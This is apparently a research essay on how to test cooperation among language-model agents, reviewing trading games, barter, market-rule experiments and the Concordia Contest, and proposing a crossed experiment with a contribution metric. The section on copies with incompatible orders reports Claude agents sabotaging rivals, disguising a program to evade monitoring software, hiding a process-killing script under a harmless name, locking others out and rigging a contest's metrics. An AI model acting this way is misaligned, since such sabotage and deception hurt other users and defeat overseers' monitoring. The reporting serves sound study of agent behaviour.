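An older experiment shows why a total can be a poor guide to how agents trade. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, 216 people played a chip-trading game in groups of three. The researchers then ran the same games with groups of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, both 2024 models.

Every player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each other colour. Since the players started with the same chips and each chip had a fixed value, all the gains from trade came from differences in their private values. If one player valued a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, both could profit if the first gave the second a blue chip for a green one. Each player made three proposals, and people received their gains in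 real money.

The researchers also wrote a trading program for the game. It kept a list of the values that the other players might have, crossed off those that didn't fit their answers to earlier offers, and proposed the trade with the highest expected profit for itself. It obtained 74% to 80% of the largest possible surplus, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, GPT-4o obtained 62% and people 59%. Gemini 1.5 Pro obtained 42% to 45% across the versions.

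GPT-4o and people reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer as many chips as they requested, which looked fair but ignored each chip's value. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and their partners usually accepted. Some of these proposals would have lost the proposer money. The trading program asked for more than it offered, and others often refused.

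GPT-4o's generosity reduced its gains even when a trade was profitable, because agents used up their chips on early deals and then couldn't accept better ones. In one example from the study, a player swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. Another player then offered ten for ten, which would have been worth $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left.

The researchers never put people, language models and the trading program in the same game. GPT-4o might have done worse against a partner that noticed how readily it gave chips away. If the GPT-4o agents had shared a goal, giving away too many chips would not have hurt them, and the test would not have revealed the problem.

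### Barter with more and more goods

Even when three agents want different things, there may be no swap between two of them that gives both what they want. Suppose Ann has apples and wants a chicken, Bob has a chicken and wants a toothbrush, and Cat has a toothbrush and wants apples. In each pair, only one person has what the other wants. All three would be satisfied if Ann traded her apples for Cat's toothbrush and then traded the toothbrush for Bob's chicken. But Ann would have to accept something she had no use for and trust that Bob would take it.

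Imas and Krishnan tested language models on this problem in an experiment they describe on Imas's blog. Each agent starts with its own good and wants another, so the number of goods grows with the number of agents. An agent can take one action per round, and it succeeds if it ends up with the good it wanted.

Barter worked in small groups, but the success rate fell below 50% once groups reached 8 to 12 agents. If twelve agents each own a different good and each wants one of the other eleven at random, there is only a 1 in 11 chance that the owner of the good an agent wants also wants what that agent has.

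Imas and Krishnan then changed the rules in three ways. Adding a central planner improved the results only slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs didn't help much either, and the agents never used the IOUs as money, although models can explain in conversation why that would be sensible. With an exchange where agents could buy and sell for money, every agent got what it wanted.

With money, Ann can sell her apples to Cat without knowing anything about Bob. The jump to 100% therefore reflects the exchange more than the agents' ability to cooperate. Imas and Krishnan also note that their exchange ran smoothly, and that a real one would have frictions such as traders running short of cash. They describe the agents only as state of the art, so the result isn't evidence for or against a particular model.

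Agents with a shared goal wouldn't need money here. They would only have to find out who wanted what. Then Ann could give her apples to Cat, Cat could give the toothbrush to Bob, and Bob could give the chicken to Ann.

### One payoff rule, different chips

Agents with the same payoff rule can value the same chip differently because of where they are on the board. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) use this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, which presents CT-Bench, a game on a four-by-four board. Two players, Red and Blue, travel from one corner to the opposite one. To enter a square, a player has to give up a chip of the square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the neutral corners. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player that doesn't gets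 nothing.

A spare chip of either colour is worth 5 points to each player. But if a red square blocks Blue's way, a red chip can be worth far more to Blue than to Red. In the main version of the game, players promise to use their own chips for each other's moves instead of swapping chips, and they can break those promises.

The hardest boards are those where Red can reach the goal alone but Blue can't. Suppose the trip takes six moves. Red can finish with ten chips and 70 points without any help, and Blue needs Red to pay for one red square. There are several deals they could make:

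| Deal | Red's points | Blue's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Red pays for one square and gets nothing | 65 | 75 | 140 |
| Each pays for one of the other's squares | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Red pays for one square, Blue for two | 75 | 65 | 140 |

Only the last deal makes both players better off than they would be alone. It also takes some planning, since Red has to choose a route through two blue squares. If the players shared a goal, any of the three deals would earn the full score, so a tester couldn't tell whether they had found one that a self-interested Red would want.

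Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B, each playing against itself. Without contracts, no model found a deal that left both players better off on any of the 40 boards of this kind. Across all boards, the models averaged 77% of the largest possible joint score. The rate at which they failed to make promised payments ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, though some players had run out of chips.

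The researchers then let players negotiate a list of squares that each would pay for, which the software enforced. The average joint score rose to 89%. On boards where Red and Blue needed each other, both reached the goal in 79% of games, up from 61%.

The wording of a contract also mattered. When the players kept their agreement as an ordinary conversation and another model decided which moves it covered, both players reached the goal in only 46% of games. These agreements covered about as many squares as before, which wasn't always enough to finish, but the players made fewer extra deals afterwards, often because they treated the problem as already solved.

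On the boards where Red needed no help, enforceable lists raised Blue's average score by 68% without significantly changing Red's. About half of these contracts gave both players the same number of squares, as in the third deal in the table, so Red still did not profit from its stronger position. Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each contract type, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

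*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) builds a more complicated economy from the board game *Sidereal Confluence*. Players trade resources, turn them into other resources and bid for assets that will help them produce more. One player may be able to turn three units of energy into a more valuable technology token, while another needs something else. All players value their final holdings with the same table, so the gains from trade come from their different production abilities and resources.

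When each model played against itself, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best, and GPT-4o-mini did much worse. Even capable models bargained passively. In one game, an agent holding a scarce token that several others wanted accepted the first reasonable offer without asking the others for a better one. Agents also invested too little early in the game, although their choices looked sensible in each turn.

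Feng and colleagues also found trades in which agents seemed to misjudge what items were worth. GPT-4o-mini gave three units of industry, worth one point each, for a ship with a listed value of one point. Claude Opus 4 offered two units of food, worth two points in all, for another ship. These trades may not have been mistakes, because players use ships to bid for assets, and a ship can be worth more than its listed value to someone who is about to win a useful auction. Feng and colleagues chose the examples by hand and don't estimate how often such trades were mistakes. Their tournament between different models had only 20 games, so its ranking is rough.

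### Copies with incompatible orders

Agents with different values don't always have something to trade. In the Anthropic experiment from August 2026, three copies of one model had to rewrite the same server software in different languages, and each copy could succeed completely only if the other two failed. The copies had the same weights and training, so their conflict came from the tasks Anthropic assigned.

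Some copies disguised their sabotage during the four-hour runs. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent gave a harmless-looking name to a script that killed rival programs. Some agents locked the others out, and some gave up.

Other runs ended in a truce once the agents realised that their rivals were also following instructions. The agents removed their malicious code, apologised in written notes and asked for a human to decide. More capable models weren't always more peaceful. Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 sometimes locked other agents out before negotiating, although almost all Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

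In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest and let the fastest version win. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its notes not to look as if it was "metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had given them. This ended the conflict, but a user who needed the program in another language might not have wanted their agent to concede.

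Anthropic also gave teams of agents a shared goal, to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, and saw different failures. In teams of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code but combined few of them, often because the changes clashed. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most clashes by each keeping largely to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and combined most of their changes.

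The two tasks differed in too many ways for a controlled comparison. But agents in the game project had no reason to disable a colleague's account or rig a contest, so Anthropic could not have learned from good teamwork there how the same models behave when their users want incompatible things.

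## How to test which differences matter

Critics of tests that use agents with identical preferences can point to contrasts like the one between Anthropic's game-building teams and its feuding copies as evidence that those tests are invalid, while defenders insist they are valid. A third view is that validity is a property of the conclusion somebody draws from a score, not of the test itself.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this idea from psychological testing to machine learning. They write it as

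M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the conclusion, and A stands for the extra assumptions that the conclusion needs.

Suppose two agents with a shared score always pick up all twelve chips. With enough representative trials, a tester can conclude that they would also collect twelve other chips. To conclude that they would trade well for two different owners, the tester has to make two further assumptions for which the score provides no evidence: that agents who divide work well also bargain well, and that these agents would act on their owners' values.

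Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the conditions it depends on, collecting evidence for and against each condition, and narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence. They apply these steps to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to measure progress in image recognition. When another team rebuilt the test set by the same method, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet is therefore better evidence of which model is best than of how often a model will be right.

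Models might rank in the same order on cooperation tests whether or not their preferences differ. If so, a test with identical preferences is good enough for choosing between them.

### Three claims and the tests that fit them

Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmark articles they reviewed defined what they measured, but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. They recommend splitting a broad quality into parts and testing each separately. For a test of cooperation, this means deciding which of several claims the score is supposed to support.

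If a company wants to know whether ten agents can run its accounts together, the test should give them a shared goal. Different preferences would only add a bargaining problem that the company doesn't have. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* describes its environment as this kind of test, one of "cooperative alignment, not strategic sophistication".

The tester still has to make sure the agents themselves do the coordinating. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) criticizes many supposed multi-agent systems for scripting every agent's role or using a central program to pass work from one model to the next. Some amount to a majority vote among models that could have worked alone. A simple control is to let the same number of agents work separately and combine their answers. If the team does no better than this, its score isn't evidence of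 teamwork.

**Restraint over a common resource.** Testing this claim doesn't require agents with different preferences either, since two people who like fish equally can empty a lake. The test does need a real temptation to take too much. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that a risk of collective failure can turn a dilemma into a coordination problem. If taking one more fish would ruin the lake for everyone, including the agent that takes it, leaving the fish is in that agent's own interest.

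The temptation also depends on whether the agents know when the game ends. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. A test without a known last round could have missed this difference.

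Models may also recognise the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 social simulations with language models, asked six recent models to guess each study's purpose from its instructions alone. They were right 65.2% of the time. More than half of the models failed to guess the purpose in only 10.5% of studies of public goods and common resources, compared with 52.2% of negotiation studies.

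The audit also recommends agents with diverse backgrounds and values, because copies of one model may reach a consensus that reflects only the model. This is limited support for the critics, because the audit is mainly about whether simulations resemble human society. According to the audit, the right design also depends on the research question. For example, making most agents selfish would prejudge the result of a general study of the public goods game, but it is appropriate in a study of how selfish people play it.

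**Trade on behalf of different people** is a case where the critics are right, because owners want different things and an agent has to find out what they want. It may also have to hide what its own owner wants. In an example from Wyse and colleagues, someone who would give ten oranges for an apple may pretend to want it less in order to give only five. Agents with a shared goal have no reason to bluff, so testing them can't show how they would handle bluffing.

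A test of this claim also needs unfamiliar partners. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* cites research in which cooperation sustained by repeated play weakened when the players differed from one another.

### The Concordia Contest

The Concordia Contest, which ran in 2024, is the nearest existing test of whether cooperation carries over to new partners and situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals through mutual gains, in many environments and with many kinds of partner. This definition is close to the first step of the strict argument, but it doesn't require the gains to come from different tastes.

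The agents played in five text-based settings, where another language model acted as game master and decided what their actions led to. Smith and colleagues didn't sort the settings by taste, but their descriptions imply the last column:

| Setting | What the agents do | Different tastes? |
|---|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends try to meet at one pub although their own preferences may pull them apart | Yes |
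| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices | The two sides differ in what a sale is worth to them |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own people happy | Partly |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose between striking for higher pay and earning today's wage | Not among the workers |
| Reality Show | Contestants play the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken (where each hopes the other will give way) | No |

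Each agent faced two mixes of partners. In "resident" scenarios, most players were copies of the agent and the rest were characters written by the organisers. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent was in the minority. The organisers' characters included naive altruists, stubborn players and players who cooperated only if others did. One team gave its agent a way to detect its own clones and cooperate with them, which could help it as a resident but not as a lone visitor.

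All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, and the 25 teams competed by writing the software around it. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Averages varied widely across scenarios, approaching 0.9 in the easiest one. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required them. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the "rational agent".

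An agent's partners also affected its ranking. The agent rated highest in the new scenarios came last in a final among the best five agents and the baseline, although other ways of counting the results put it fourth of six. The winner of the final had previously ranked fourth. Its designer had told it to look for common ground with the others without forgetting its own expected profit.

The contest can't settle the dispute about preferences, because Pub Coordination differs from Reality Show in its story, its rules, the skills it needs and its players' tastes. Any of these could explain a gap between the two scores. The contest also had only 14 new scenarios, and several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests that these teams had fitted their designs to the practice scenarios.

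### Changing preferences and rules separately

*Emergence from Emergence* (2025) isolates the effect of preferences better. Its agents, which aren't language models, learn to trade in a simulated financial market and differ in their patience and their attitude to risk. When the researchers gave every agent the average level of a trait, total utility fell substantially. But changing preferences also changes how much utility the agents could achieve, so a lower total doesn't show that they traded worse. A fair comparison would measure the agents' gains as a share of the maximum possible gains.

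*Artificial Institutions* keeps preferences fixed and changes the rules. Its buyers value a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and its sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Four models traded under five sets of rules. In the call market, everyone submits a sealed price and the software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In the two posted markets, one side names prices and the other takes them or leaves them. In bilateral bargaining, the software pairs traders at random and each makes one proposal. These are the efficiencies, in percent:

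| Model | Call market | Sellers post prices | Buyers post prices | Double auction | Bilateral bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92.3 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5 | 98.2 | 74.8 | 85.8 | 89.1 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8 | 54.8 | 51.1 | 81.4 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 68.2 | 59.8 | 35.2 | 81.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first in the call market but last in the double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from last to second. So the rankings changed with the market rules, although they had carried over from one set of photographs to another. An experimenter who changed the agents' preferences and the rules together could easily mistake an effect of the rules for an effect of the preferences.

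### An experiment that crosses the two

A crossed experiment would run every combination of preferences and rules. In the simplest version, two agents hold whole units of two goods, x and y, and may make one swap. With the same tastes, each agent scores √(xy) points for its own bundle. With different tastes, agent A scores x^0.8·y^0.2 and agent B scores x^0.2·y^0.8.

| Condition | A starts with (x, y) | B starts with (x, y) | Largest possible total gain | Random agents' share of it |
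|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal: each scores the sum of both agents' points | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 2.00 | 74% |
| Same tastes, same endowments | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0 | Undefined |
| Same tastes, different endowments | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 2.00 | 81% |
| Different tastes, same endowments | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 2.13 | 82% |

The last column assumes constrained random agents that keep proposing swaps until they find one that lowers neither agent's score.

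In the last two conditions, swapping three units for three produces the largest gain, the gains are about the same size, and random agents do about equally well. So if a language model does much better in one of them, the difference probably comes from how it deals with tastes or endowments.

Each agent should see both starting bundles. It should see only its own scoring rule, except under the shared goal. An agent that assumes its partner is like itself will then be right when their tastes are the same, but when their tastes differ, it will see two equal bundles and wrongly conclude that there is nothing to gain. Critics say that tests with identical preferences don't penalize this assumption, and the comparison would show whether models make it.

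The second condition is a control in which the right result is no trade. Even a one-for-one swap of a single unit would lower each agent's score from 5 to 4.90. Agents that trade anyway have misunderstood their values or are agreeing for the sake of agreeing. The software has to allow trades that lower scores in this condition, since otherwise every model would pass.

The experiment needs at least two institutions. One could be free bargaining with up to eight messages. In the other, each agent could privately mark every swap it would accept, and the software would pick at random from the swaps both had marked. The choice of institution may matter a lot, since *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports significantly better outcomes under formal matching rules than under free negotiation.

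Constrained random agents, a simple rule-based program, and language models would each play under every combination. The program could consider only even swaps, propose the one that is best for itself, and accept any offer that doesn't lower its score. It would collect the whole gain in all three conditions where a gain is possible, and would correctly refuse to trade in the control. Language models could match the program but not beat it, so the researchers should add markets in which even swaps aren't enough, for example with ten goods.

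A simple program is also a useful comparison in practice. *BLAST* (2026), which simulates trade in radio spectrum, compared language-model agents with a program that used fixed formulas. In one scenario, the language models were more efficient than the program in a second-price auction (64.9% against 55.4%), where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. They were less efficient than the program in direct sales. In another scenario, the language models tied with the program under two sets of rules and did slightly worse in the second-price auction.

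Before comparing conditions, a researcher should check that each model acts on its assigned values when it chooses alone. The instructions should then change as little as possible between conditions. The prompt in *Who Should Know What?* has separate slots for an agent's value and for what it knows about the others, so a researcher can change one without changing any other words. Payoffs should also stay about the same size. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found, in 12,000 games between pairs of agents, that changing the scale of the payoffs changed how much models cooperated, even though the strategic problem stayed the same.

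### Measuring what the agents add

Raw efficiency mixes the agents' contribution with that of the rules. A tester can separate them by asking how much of the gain that random agents leave uncollected the tested agents manage to collect:

contribution = (E_agent − E_random) / (1 − E_random).

Here E_agent and E_random are the efficiencies of the two kinds of agent in the same market under the same rules. A score of 0 means no better than random, and 1 means that the agents collected everything. Suppose random agents reach 0.90, as in the earlier market with four traders. Agents at 0.95 have collected half of what was left:

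(0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5.

Agents that reach 0.67 get a score of (0.67 − 0.90) / 0.10 = −2.3, which means they lost more than twice as much as perfect agents could have added.

The measure becomes unstable when random agents are nearly perfect. In Gode and Sunder's markets, the students reached 97.6% efficiency and the constrained random traders 98.7%, so a gap of 1.1 percentage points gives the students a contribution of about −0.85. If random agents reach exactly 100%, the formula divides by zero. The measure is also undefined in the control condition, where efficiency can't be calculated because no gain is possible. For that condition, the tester should report how often the agents traded and how many points they lost. For the others, the tester should report the raw efficiencies alongside the contribution, each with a margin of error. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues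 reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Some rules also make full efficiency impossible. The bilateral bargaining in *Artificial Institutions* paired buyers and sellers at random, so a buyer could face a seller whose cost was too high for them to gain from trading. Even if every pair that could gain had traded, efficiency would have averaged only about 84%. Constrained random traders would have averaged about 18% if sellers drew their asks from anywhere up to 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents reached 81%, close to the 84% limit. The formula gives them a contribution of 0.77, but replacing the 1 in its denominator with 0.84 raises this to about 0.95.

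### Who gets the gain

The contribution can be high even when the deal is very unequal. In the condition with the same tastes and different endowments, A could give two units of x for four of y. A's score would rise from 4 to 6 and B's would stay at 4, so B's owner would gain nothing. Efficiency would still be 100%, because the total is the largest possible.

In *Artificial Institutions*, efficiency was almost the same whether sellers posted the prices (66.5%) or buyers did (66.2%). But buyers got 83.7% of the surplus when sellers posted prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them. The side that posted prices made generous offers and gave away most of the surplus.

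Unless the agents have the same goal, the tester should report each side's share of the gain and have every model play both roles, so that an advantage of the role isn't mistaken for an advantage of the model.

### What each position predicts

The researchers would rank the models by contribution in each of the three conditions with possible gains, separately for each institution, and then compare the rankings. Psychologists use similar comparisons to validate tests: two measures of the same quality should agree, and measures of different qualities should not. With only four models, two random rankings would be identical one time in 24, so a dozen or more models would be better. Each condition also needs a repeat run, because a difference between two conditions' rankings means little if the rankings also change when the same condition is repeated.

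| Position | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents need different tastes | Models rank differently with different tastes than in the other two conditions | The ranking with the same tastes and different endowments matches the one with different tastes |
| Identical preferences are enough | Models rank much the same in all three conditions | Models that do well under a shared goal or with the same tastes repeatedly do badly with different tastes |
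| Validity depends on the claim | The two bargaining conditions agree with each other but not with the shared goal | All three conditions agree, or the two bargaining conditions disagree |

The third position, that it depends on the claim, could fit any result until its supporters name the difference that matters. The prediction in the table is for supporters who think that difference is whether each agent has to bargain for its own share. Someone who thought the main difficulty was learning an unfamiliar taste would make the same prediction as the critics.

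The experiment would test whether results from one kind of test predict results in another. No ranking could settle whether the word "cooperation" includes teamwork or covers only trade between agents with different tastes.

Affonso's results already weaken the broad version of the defenders' prediction. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the more cooperative models didn't demand less when they bargained over a division. Average demands were between 32% and 51% whatever the cooperation rate. These results don't support the critics either, because the players had the same payoff rule in both kinds of game, which shows that models can rank differently in the two without any difference in preferences.

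The choice of models also affects such comparisons. In coordination games, all 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85, so small errors could reorder many of them. Rankings can also go out of date quickly. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano.

The rankings might also change more between institutions than between preferences. The reversals in *Artificial Institutions* make this plausible, and it would count against both sides in the original dispute. If so, a company choosing a trading agent would learn more from a test with its own market's rules and roughly similar preferences than from one with the right preferences and different rules.
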